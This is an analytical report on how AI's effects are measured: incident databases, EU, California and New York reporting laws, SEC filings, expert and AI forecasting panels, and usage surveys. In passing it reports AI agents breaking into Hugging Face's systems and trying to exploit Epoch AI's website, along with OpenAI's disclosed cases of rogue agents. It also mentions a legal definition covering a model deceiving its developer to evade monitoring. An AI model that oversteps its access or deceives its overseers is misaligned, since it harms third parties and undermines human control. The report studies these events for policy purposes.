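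*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), published at hackingincidents.ai, covers only cyberattacks in which the attackers used AI or credibly appear to have done so. It grades the evidence of AI use in each attack. "Confirmed" means that the model's provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator has stated that AI was used and has evidence such as recovered prompts. "Strong" means that a credible security firm or agency has inferred it from traces such as code style. "Suspected" covers thin or second-hand evidence, including attackers' own boasts. The grades are useful because a reader can check whether a trend holds without the weaker cases.

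| Collection | Scope | What one entry is | Updates | Size | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | An event or continuing episode, with its reports | Continual, sometimes years after the event | Incident numbers up to 1828 in mid-November 2026 | Download of the complete database |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Harm and plausible harm reported in the news | A cluster of news articles | Daily | About 19,672 incidents and hazards in early December 2026 | Online search, under the OECD's general terms |
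| AIAAIC Repository | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms or automation | A public event that causes or could cause harm | As its editors add cases | At least 1,000 incidents that the AI Incident Database lacks | Online spreadsheet |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | The AI Incident Database's cases, with added labels | An incident from that database | In batches | Follows the AI Incident Database | Online views with filters |
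| AI Hacking Incidents | Cyberattacks since 2023 with stated or suspected AI use | One attack operation | Aims for daily | 289 on 17 November 2026 | Data section on its website |

Adding up the sizes in the table would count many events more than once. Allmendinger and colleagues merged the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's monitor, then removed duplicates and reports that involved no actual harm. This left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. Of these, 6,129 appeared only in the OECD's monitor, whose website showed more than 17,000 entries at the time.

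### The headline counts and why they move

The most quoted series is the AI Incident Database's annual count, which Stanford's AI Index reports. It stayed below 100 incidents a year until 2022, then reached 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55% in a year. The OECD's monitor produces much larger numbers. Stanford HAI reports that the monitor's monthly count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded for all of 2025.

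AI-assisted cyberattacks show the steepest growth. *AI Hacking Incidents* lists 5 for 2023, 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. Of these 289 attacks, 146 count as confirmed, 110 as strong and 33 as suspected. AI's role also seems to be changing. AI reportedly carried out part of the attack itself in none of the 2024 cases, 13 of the 80 in 2025 and 79 of the 177 in 2026. Only 57 of the 289 attacks have reports from two or more independent publishers. According to the site, its counts are of published reports, which may differ from what happened.

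Totals for past years keep changing, mainly because editors are still finding old cases. The AI Incident Database added 148 incident numbers between May and July 2026. Of the first 100, 40 are for events before 2026, including 32 from 2025. One of those 32 is the death of the Montreal web developer in July 2025. These 32 additions alone would raise Stanford's figure for 2025 from 362 to 394, and the editors still have many months of later cases to add.

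This backlog makes the most recent year's count lower than it will eventually be. The bias reverses when editors put more effort into current events. Incident numbers rose by about 575 between the start of November 2025 and mid-November 2026, but part of that increase reflects how many reports the editors processed, so it is not a count of new harms in that period.

The OECD's past figures change for a different reason. In November 2024 the monitor switched from older machine-learning methods to language models, and the OECD has been reclassifying earlier entries to match, so the total can fall as well as rise. One copy of the website, whose newest entry was dated 14 September 2026, showed about 17,629 incidents and hazards. Another copy, whose newest entry was dated two days later, showed about 17,048. The reclassification may explain the drop, though the OECD gives no reason for it on the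 site.

The MIT tracker has changed its labels too. *June 2025 Update of AI Incident Tracker* (2025) describes relabelling the whole dataset with a revised tool and replacing a 0 to 10 severity scale with a 1 to 5 scale. Relabelling everything keeps the years comparable, but severity scores copied from the site before June 2025 don't match the current scale.

An organisation that quotes any of these counts should note the date it looked them up. Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026) covers 2012 to 2025, and the site offers the data as a spreadsheet. This series is easier to cite than a live database, but it updates only once a year. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage, which avoids relying on the total.

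### What the law requires companies to report

Press reports leave out what companies do not disclose, so supporters of incident data want mandatory reporting. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) pointed out that the United States had no coordinated policy for collecting data on AI incidents. The European Union, California and New York have since passed laws that require some reporting.

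| Law | Who must report | What | To whom, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants | Serious incidents | National market surveillance authorities, within 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death and 15 otherwise |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, without undue delay |
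| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose systems | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents, defined as in California | The state's Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours |

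The EU's definition of a "serious incident" is close to the OECD's but stricter, and it excludes near misses. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law on fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

California's definition of a "critical safety incident" is much narrower. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds. Two are unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and loss of control over a model, which count only if they cause death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth, which requires no actual harm, is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that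 materially raises catastrophic risk.

In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. California officials said that the incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, a research organisation on AI governance. Under the state's definition, a developer does not have to report that its AI agent broke into another company's computers if nobody was injured and the agent did not deceive the developer in the way the law describes.

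OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. But GovAI notes that EU rules do not require an independent investigation or require developers to share what they learned with the rest of the industry. GovAI recommends extending mandatory reports to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. New York's law would not close the gap, because it uses California's definition. An earlier version would have set an even higher threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

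Little of what companies report under these laws will reach the public. The EU AI Act sends serious incident reports to authorities and does not require companies to publish them. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services is to publish only anonymised, aggregated information, once a year from 2027. A published report may reveal a security hole that others could exploit, and a company that expects bad publicity may describe its failures less frankly. But confidentiality makes long-run monitoring much harder. Outsiders cannot link a report in an anonymous total to an entry in a public database, so they cannot work out how many serious cases the press missed.

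A bill in the US Congress, H.R. 9333, would define terms such as hazard, accident and security incident, and set a path towards federal reporting. McGregor expects a difficult political fight over the thresholds and would start with security incidents, because governments have long collected reports on software vulnerabilities.

### What companies disclose

Companies know most about their own failures and have a strong reason not to write them down. Under US law, people who sue over a defective product must show that it harmed them, and a court can order the company to hand over its internal records. A frank account of a failure would help engineers everywhere, but McGregor points out that it would also help the plaintiffs' lawyers. The risk has grown since March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending.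 Many companies collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without calling anything a harm.

Some incidents become public anyway, because the company or the affected party discloses them. By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's October article *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. A longer list could mean that the agents are misbehaving more often, or that OpenAI is looking harder or disclosing more. Epoch AI reported that AI agents run by Trajectory Labs, a safety-testing firm, had tried to exploit Epoch's website in late October 2026. The AI Incident Database recorded the report as incident 1828.

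In a survey of business leaders by the AI Index and McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported AI incidents in 2024, and the same share did in 2025. Among organisations that reported any, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. This suggests that incidents became more frequent in organisations that already had them, but the figures may rest on few respondents because so few organisations were affected.

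US securities filings are one of the few places where companies have to describe AI risks in public. Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can be held liable for misleading statements. Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether these filings mention the kinds of harm that AI systems go on to cause. They collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies and used a language model to sort the filings' warnings and recorded AI incidents into the same 24 types of risk. On a sample of 100 incidents, the model's labels agreed closely with a human coder's.

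Two cases from November 2024 show how the matching works. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Alphabet, Google's parent company, warned of the type of risk in the chatbot case in filings made both before and after the incident. Its filings contained no warning that matched the Turkish case.

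The study could make this comparison for 1,901 incidents:

| When the company's filings disclosed the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the incident and afterwards | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor afterwards | 950 | 50.0% |

Company filings disclosed the type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues think that companies disclose a harm when it could cost them money. A customer whose data leaks can sue, but no particular person has a claim when the quality of public information declines. Fraud fits this explanation, since the victims bear most of the loss when criminals advertise a deepfake scam on a platform, and 42% of fraud incidents had no matching disclosure.

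Companies had warned in advance of 1% of the harms to society. To check whether the matches between warnings and incidents arose by chance, because companies list many technical risks and few social ones, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within the same year. By chance alone, companies would have warned of 29% of these harms.

Disclosure has improved since the release of ChatGPT. The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But a match means only that the filing mentions the same type of risk, often in a general sentence about the company's AI, not that the company admitted to anything. Among the 845 incidents with disclosure before and after, companies left the relevant passage unchanged in 45% of cases and made only unspecific edits in another 44%. Companies themselves reported 33 of the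 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%.

The filings are useful for monitoring which AI risks companies expect to cost them money and how that list grows from year to year, but they are almost useless for finding out what went wrong. They also leave out some of the most important companies, such as OpenAI, which was not registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission but appears in more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involved no registered company.

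## The view that forecasts should fill the gap between today's data and later effects

A power company may need several years to plan, buy and install protection against failures caused by AI systems. If it waits until an incident database shows that such failures are common, the protection will come too late. It also can't rely on benchmark scores alone, because they don't give the probability of a failure. Supporters of forecasting think that organisations in this position should collect explicit probabilities from people with relevant knowledge and update them as evidence comes in.

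The main advocates of this view are the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and score predictions, and Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. Philip Tetlock, the institute's chief scientist, wants precise, policy-relevant predictions to replace "overconfident proclamations", according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Others can check the record of someone who attaches numbers and dates to dozens of predictions, while an executive who announces that AI will transform society can claim success after almost any outcome.

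Forecasts also provide a baseline for judging new data. Using a 2022 grant, Metaculus asked forecasters to predict how indicators of human progress from Our World in Data would change over the next century, and *Forecasting Our World in Data* covers 30 of them. When a new figure comes out, readers can compare it with the forecast as well as last year's value. A sudden halt in a trend needs more explanation if forecasters expected the trend to continue.

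### Where the forecasts come from

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the institute's survey of a fixed group of people, run about once a month in rounds called waves. At its launch in 2025, the panel had 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy, about 1,400 members of the US public, and 60 superforecasters, people who had made unusually accurate predictions in earlier geopolitical tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the white paper that introduced the survey, argues that there had been little systematic work on what experts and the public expect from AI.

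When a survey recruits new respondents each time, a change in the average answer may only reflect who replied. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that surveying the same experts again may help separate real changes of mind from noise.

In April and May 2026, for example, panellists in LEAP's eighth wave again rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who had also taken the first wave nine months earlier. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most respondents, 74%, stayed within one level of their first answer.

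On Metaculus, anyone can forecast and revise their number until the question closes, and the site combines the answers into a community forecast. This produces a continuous series, whereas LEAP provides snapshots. Metaculus also hand-picks professional forecasters, called Pros, for some questions. Volunteers choose which questions to answer, so an important but dull one may attract few of them.

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, such as $1, if an event happens. A price of 30 cents then corresponds to a probability of roughly 30%. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. In *The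 AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander complains that prediction markets cover only a small sample of questions of general interest. They are also poorly suited to slow social effects, since a contract on 2040 would tie up traders' money for 14 years.

AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, runs an annual survey that anyone can answer. Respondents forecast a short list of year-end figures, such as benchmark scores and the revenue of AI companies.

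| Source | Who forecasts | When the forecast changes | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | Experts, superforecasters and the US public | When the institute repeats a question | Effects expected between 2030 and 2100 | Many answers can't be checked for years |
| Metaculus | Volunteers, selected professionals and AI programs | Whenever a participant revises a number | Questions tied to a published figure or a clear event | Uneven attention across questions |
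| Prediction markets | Traders | With each trade | Prominent events in the near future | Few contracts on slow effects |
| AI Digest survey | Anyone who fills it in | Once a year | AI progress over the coming year | Too short a horizon for most social effects |

### How a forecast gets a score

Each of these sources needs resolution criteria, which are rules set in advance for deciding how a question turned out. The question "Will AI make cybercrime much worse?" has none. "Will the FBI report more than $30 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime for 2026?" is much better, because anyone can look up the answer in the FBI's report. The criteria still need to cover whether a later correction counts and what happens if the FBI changes its categories.

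The Brier score measures how far a probability was from the outcome:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. Suppose Ana gives the FBI question a 70% chance and Ben gives it 40%. If losses exceed $30 billion, Ana scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and Ben scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. If they don't, Ana scores 0.49 and Ben scores 0.16. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time.

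This rule rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. If Ana believes the chance is 70% and reports that, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 100% would raise it to 0.30, and reporting 50% would raise it to 0.25.

A forecaster's result on one question is weak evidence of skill, because events with a 30% chance happen fairly often. Researchers therefore average scores over many questions. The groups they compare should answer the same questions, since easy ones produce good scores for everybody. Nobody can score forecasts about 2050 until then. The usual substitute is a forecaster's record on shorter-term questions, and for AI that record is mixed at best. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) finds that superforecasters, experts and the public all expected slower progress than the past 18 months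 brought.

### What the panel expected in mid-2026

In LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and covered major risks, panellists estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports median estimates of 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

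The damage threshold is 100 times the $1 billion in California's reporting law, so an AI failure that cost $20 billion and killed nobody would not count. Forecasters most often expected a qualifying event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, which gives power companies and hospitals some idea of which risks to look for.

Experts and superforecasters also said when they would expect the event, assuming that it happens at all. Both groups put a one-in-four chance on its coming by 2031 and an even chance on 2035. Multiplying the two answers gives the overall probability for the nearer date:

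chance by 2031 ≈ chance by 2050 × chance that it comes by 2031, if it comes

For the experts this is 0.62 × 0.25, or roughly 15%, and for the superforecasters 0.70 × 0.25, or about 17%. Spread evenly over the intervening years, the experts' figure is around 3% a year, which a power company can use more easily than a statement about 2050.

The product is only approximate because 62% and 25% are medians of two separate sets of answers. The expert in the middle of one set may be far from the middle of the other. Three invented experts show the effect:

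| Invented expert | Event by 2050 | By 2031, if it happens | Implied chance by 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| B | 62% | 25% | 15.5% |
| C | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| Median | 62% | 25% | 12% |

Multiplying the medians gives 15.5%, but the more accurate method, multiplying each expert's two answers and then taking the median, gives 12%. The institute used a similar method to calculate AI's share of this century's total catastrophic risk. It worked out each respondent's ratio and then took the median, which for experts was 67% if AI progress is rapid and roughly 30% if it is slow.

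A catastrophe here means an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If progress is slow, the median expert gives an AI-related catastrophe a 0.08% chance by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. The institute calls this roughly a fivefold increase, which fits the 2050 and 2100 figures, but the 2030 figure rises more than twelvefold.

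Estimates of such small probabilities are sensitive to how the question is asked. In an earlier survey by the institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw examples of other rare events. So the ranking of the slow and rapid scenarios deserves more trust than the 0.08% figure.

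### Yearly checkpoints from a conditional forecast

A conditional forecast gives the probability or size of an outcome, assuming that something else happens first. In the institute's Wave 9, experts predicted the cybercrime losses that the FBI would report under each of two scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

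Reported losses doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, growing about 27% a year. The last column below extrapolates losses at that rate, for comparison with the expert medians.

| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress | Growth continues at 27% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | about $27 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | about $43 billion |
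| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | about $87 billion |

An organisation can start checking these forecasts before 2031, when the FBI publishes its total for 2026. A figure near $25 billion would fit the slow path better, and one near $31 billion would fit the rapid path better. The institute gives no medians for 2027, but interpolating between its figures gives about $30 billion for the slow path and $39 billion for the rapid path.

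The median expert expects losses to grow more slowly than in the past in both scenarios. Even with rapid AI progress, the forecast for 2031 is well below a simple continuation of the past trend. Experts do give a one-in-four chance of losses of $93 billion or more by 2031 if progress is rapid. But if losses reached $70 billion, growth would have slowed from 27% to about 22% a year, so it would be wrong to conclude that AI had made cybercrime accelerate.

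We can't confidently identify the path from one year's total, because the medians for 2026 are only $6 billion apart. A few enormous thefts, or a campaign that persuades more victims to report fraud, could produce a difference that large. Many respondents expected AI-enabled deception, such as deepfakes and personalised messages, to drive the losses, so a breakdown by type of fraud would test their reasoning better than the total.

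The scenarios can also become outdated. In the panel's original description of slow progress, AI systems in 2030 rarely found workable new solutions to difficult problems. The forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026) pointed out in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that by August 2026 language models could already solve important open problems in mathematics. Other parts of the slow scenario may still hold, but anyone who uses its column as a checkpoint should reread the description each year.

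### Wording that spoils a forecast

In LEAP's first wave, the institute asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best match for what had happened. The result, 23%, is widely quoted as the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, a probability the institute had not asked for.

The probability a panellist gives a scenario can differ a lot from her forecast of the share of colleagues who will choose it. For example, she might give rapid progress a 20% chance, and expect 90% of her colleagues to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. The average share she should expect is then 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%. If she reports the single most likely share instead, her answer is 10%. A reader who sees only her answer can't work out the probability she gave.

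After readers pointed out the problem in late 2025, the institute corrected its report. The new wording, recorded in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, is that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The correction fixes the description, but some panellists had probably misread the question too, and at least one superforecaster admitted to doing so. The panel's answers may therefore mix probabilities with predicted vote shares.

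The institute used a vote of the panel because no official statistic will record whether progress was "rapid", and a vote at least gives a result that it can score. It handled the same difficulty better in Wave 8, when it asked for the probability that more than half of panellists would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert's answer of 80% is a genuine probability, though it is the probability of a vote, not of artificial general intelligence existing. An organisation that writes its own questions could also ask people directly what they believe, and accept that nobody will be able to score the answers.

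The opposite problem is a near-miss, in which precise wording excludes an event that matters. In Wave 9, the median expert and superforecaster gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Experts gave a 25% chance that this would happen by 2028. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The Forecasting Research Institute decided the order did not meet its criterion because Anthropic had already released both models.

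That decision was correct, since changing the rule afterwards would make the scores worthless. But a ministry that followed only the official result would have recorded no restriction in a month when a government cut off access to two leading models. It could avoid this by logging near-misses next to each question, or by also asking a broader question, such as whether a government will restrict access to any AI model, released or not.

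Some forecasting questions never get an answer. In the summer of 2026, Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor US democracy, published forecasts by experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies side by side. Its page *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) tracks which questions Metaculus has resolved and which it has annulled, meaning that no outcome counts and nobody gets a score.

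### AI forecasters and the cost of staying current

Forecasts lose value quickly as they age, and until recently they were expensive to replace. Alexander estimates that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. AI forecasters, which are language models set up to search for evidence and produce a probability, can do the same job far more cheaply and quickly, but whether that helps depends on their accuracy.

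Metaculus compares forecasting bots with its professional forecasters every season. In summer 2026, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The professionals' lead had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 points in spring 2026.

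The best individual forecasters are still human. Pros took the top four places in Wilson's combined ranking and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten a season earlier. Adding more bots didn't help, as a team of all 274 lost to the Pros by 12.08 points per question. An organisation that wants cheap forecasts has to choose its AI systems by their track records.

Results from ForecastBench, the institute's own test, support the same conclusion. In October 2025 superforecasters were more accurate on it than the best AI model, with a Brier score of 0.081 compared with 0.101, according to *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026). The institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the gap had probably closed by July 2026.

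Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, disputes how much this means. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from 2024 and that sports or climate records can settle many of the questions. The company also suspects some AI systems of copying market prices, which would make them useless for questions that have no market. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the last objection matters a great deal for monitoring because few markets exist for AI's long-run effects.

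The Metaculus results are strong evidence that bots and Pros are nearly equal on short-term questions, since both answered the same questions in the same season. Nobody has comparable evidence for questions about 2040. Alexander also lists conditional forecasts, like those in the cybercrime table, among the remaining challenges.

The institute uses AI forecasters in its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) to update forecasts on a large set of risk questions every week. It calls the method a supplement to asking people. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) explains that AIRO takes the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, no more than one from each model family, and reports the median of their answers. On 10 September 2026, the median forecast was a 0.47% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 and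 a 6% chance by 2050. LEAP's experts had forecast 0.3% and 2% on a similar question.

AIRO also links its forecasts to capability. The four models' median forecast for the leading score on the index in March 2027 was 176. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the estimated risk of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high. If the leading score turns out to be well above 176, readers can use this result to judge roughly how much higher the models' risk estimates would have been.

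At this price, an organisation could update 50 questions a week, or 2,600 forecasts a year. People would still have to write good criteria, decide outcomes and read the near-misses, and this work would then be the main expense. Weekly updates also make forecasts harder to compare over time, because AIRO replaces its forecasters whenever better models appear. In September the individual forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% by Claude Opus 5 to 7.5% by GPT-6 Astra, so a change of models could move the median even if nothing in the world had changed that week. Anyone who builds a similar series should store each model's forecasts separately and run the old and new models together for a few weeks before switching.

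## The view that usage records and official statistics come first

AI affects society only once people use it, so a fourth group would measure use and its results directly. Stein and colleagues argue that tests before release can't fully predict a system's effects, because these depend on how people, organisations and other software interact with it. For example, two hospitals might buy the same model to draft discharge letters. If doctors check every draft in one hospital and sign them unread in the other, the risk to patients will differ even though the model's benchmark score is the same. Schwartz and colleagues think the biggest weakness of benchmarks is probably that they leave out how people interpret an AI system's output and act on it.

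Stein and colleagues want governments to link records of which industries use which models, what people use the applications for, and what harms or benefits follow. For example, governments could ask companies how many AI requests come from each industry and region. Statisticians could then check whether jobs or wages change more where people use AI more. There are precedents in other fields. The US Food and Drug Administration links population data on a drug's effects to doctors' observations of individual patients, and can require a warning or withdraw the drug. Britain's Office for National Statistics receives aggregated data from payment companies, and a 2017 law lets it compel businesses to answer its surveys.

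Mogensen and Stockton's *Beyond benchmarks* quotes Ajeya Cotra, the METR researcher whose forecast of time horizons proved too low, calling observed productivity "the ultimate real-world measure". She would start inside the AI companies, where a feedback loop of AI improving AI would first appear. She wants companies to publish the share of code changes that AI both wrote and reviewed, with little human involvement. Chief executives like to announce how much of their code AI writes, but people may still be checking all of it. Pooling the companies' figures anonymously would not hide much, because there are so few leading companies, and Cotra doubts that a small government agency with confidential access could interpret the evidence fast enough.

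Anthropic released some figures of this kind in October 2026. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Code per person and sales per representative had risen, and junior positions made up a smaller share of technical hiring. But an hour of agent work is not worth as much as an hour of human work. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Anthropic also sells these agents, and other employers may not follow the same path.

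### What AI companies publish about use

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on what people do with Claude. Software sorts conversations by task, purpose (work, personal or coursework) and whether the user delegates the task or works through it with Claude. Each edition used to draw on a single week of conversations. The fifth, published in March 2026, used a million conversations from 5 to 12 February, according to PPC Land. Anthropic (2026) began sampling conversations every day for the June 2026 edition.

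Data from a single week can be misleading. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, requests about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. If Anthropic had sampled only that week, readers might have concluded that tax advice was becoming one of Claude's main uses. Daily sampling solves this problem but makes the new figures harder to compare with the old ones.

Anthropic infers occupations from tasks, so a teacher who asks Claude to debug a spreadsheet may add to the count for programming. The data on business software cover only requests sent directly through Anthropic and exclude other companies' models. Anthropic has also linked usage to a survey of about 9,700 users, but the sample is far from typical, since only 12% were women and roughly 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US employees. In a separate pilot, Anthropic let three outside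 institutions design their own studies of its usage data, which reduces dependence on questions the company chooses. An archived copy from November shows that Anthropic had last updated the index's public dashboard on 26 June.

OpenAI's equivalent is Signals, and its *Signals individual data* (2026), updated on 26 October, covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026. OpenAI's documentation for the first version describes a sample of 100,000 messages a month from adults. Language models label each message by topic and purpose, and OpenAI adds random noise to the totals so that nobody can learn about a particular message from the published figures.

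The files in that first version contain shares and rankings but no totals. If everyone sent twice as many messages of every kind, the shares would not change. A country can also fall in the rankings while its own use is growing. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica climbed furthest in the ranking of use per person in the second quarter. Product launches also affect the figures. The share of messages involving images and other media rose to 7.8% after OpenAI released a new image generator in April.

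The individual data exclude company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If an employer buys ChatGPT for staff who previously used personal accounts, their work disappears from these data even though it continues. OpenAI publishes separate figures for organisations. A health service would learn little from the individual data about people in crisis, because the topics are broad. The first version groups conversations about relationships and personal reflection with greetings and role play. OpenAI disclosed its figures on distressed users separately.

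### How many businesses use AI

The US Census Bureau runs the most frequent official survey of business use of AI. The Bureau contacts 200,000 businesses every two weeks from a panel of 1.2 million, so each business answers about once every 12 weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The Bureau asks whether the business used AI in the past two weeks and whether it expects to in the next six months.

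*AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, then jumped to about 18%. Much of that jump came from a change in the survey question. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that the old question asked about AI used in producing goods or services and was not meant to cover simple tasks such as drafting emails. Since November 2025 the Bureau has asked about AI used in any business function.

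In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the old series in which AI use by large companies appeared to be falling. The survey question changed two months later, so no consistent series shows whether the apparent decline continued. Willison's chart of responses to the new question shows AI use growing steadily among firms of every size, reaching 40.7% by October 2026 among those with at least 250 employees. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which republishes the Bureau's data, shows the rate for all US businesses rising from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey that ended on 4 October 2026.

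Other measures give much higher numbers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of people surveyed in November 2025 used generative AI for work. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) puts the share of businesses paying for an AI product at more than half by September 2026. A spending measure misses free tools, and its result depends on whose records it uses.

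Part of the difference comes from firm size. Imagine nine firms with 10 employees each and one with 210. If only the large firm uses AI, the adoption rate is 10% of firms, but 70% of employees work for a firm that uses it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds a smaller gap of the same kind, with a rate of 18% when every firm counts equally and 32% when firms are weighted by employment. The weighted figure is more useful for questions about workers, though it doesn't show how many of a firm's employees use AI.

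The Bureau's question about plans has become a fairly good short-term predictor of AI use. TechInformed describes a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that compares these plans with what firms reported six months later. Firms surveyed in the third quarter of 2023 expected the share using AI to rise by more than 25%, but it rose by 14%. At the end of 2025, over 20% of firms planned to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it by the second quarter of 2026.

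| Series | What it counts | New data | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Economic Index | Claude conversations, by task, purpose and degree of delegation | Every few months, from daily samples | Other companies' models, and users' actual jobs |
| OpenAI Signals, individual data | ChatGPT messages, by topic and purpose | Monthly figures, released in batches | Company accounts and Codex |
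| Census Bureau business survey | Businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | Every two weeks | How heavily each business uses AI |

### Official statistics as AI indicators

Statistical agencies measured output, jobs and income long before chatbots existed. Their series have stable definitions and cover people who never use AI but may still be affected by it. But almost everything else in the economy affects these series too, which makes AI's effect hard to isolate.

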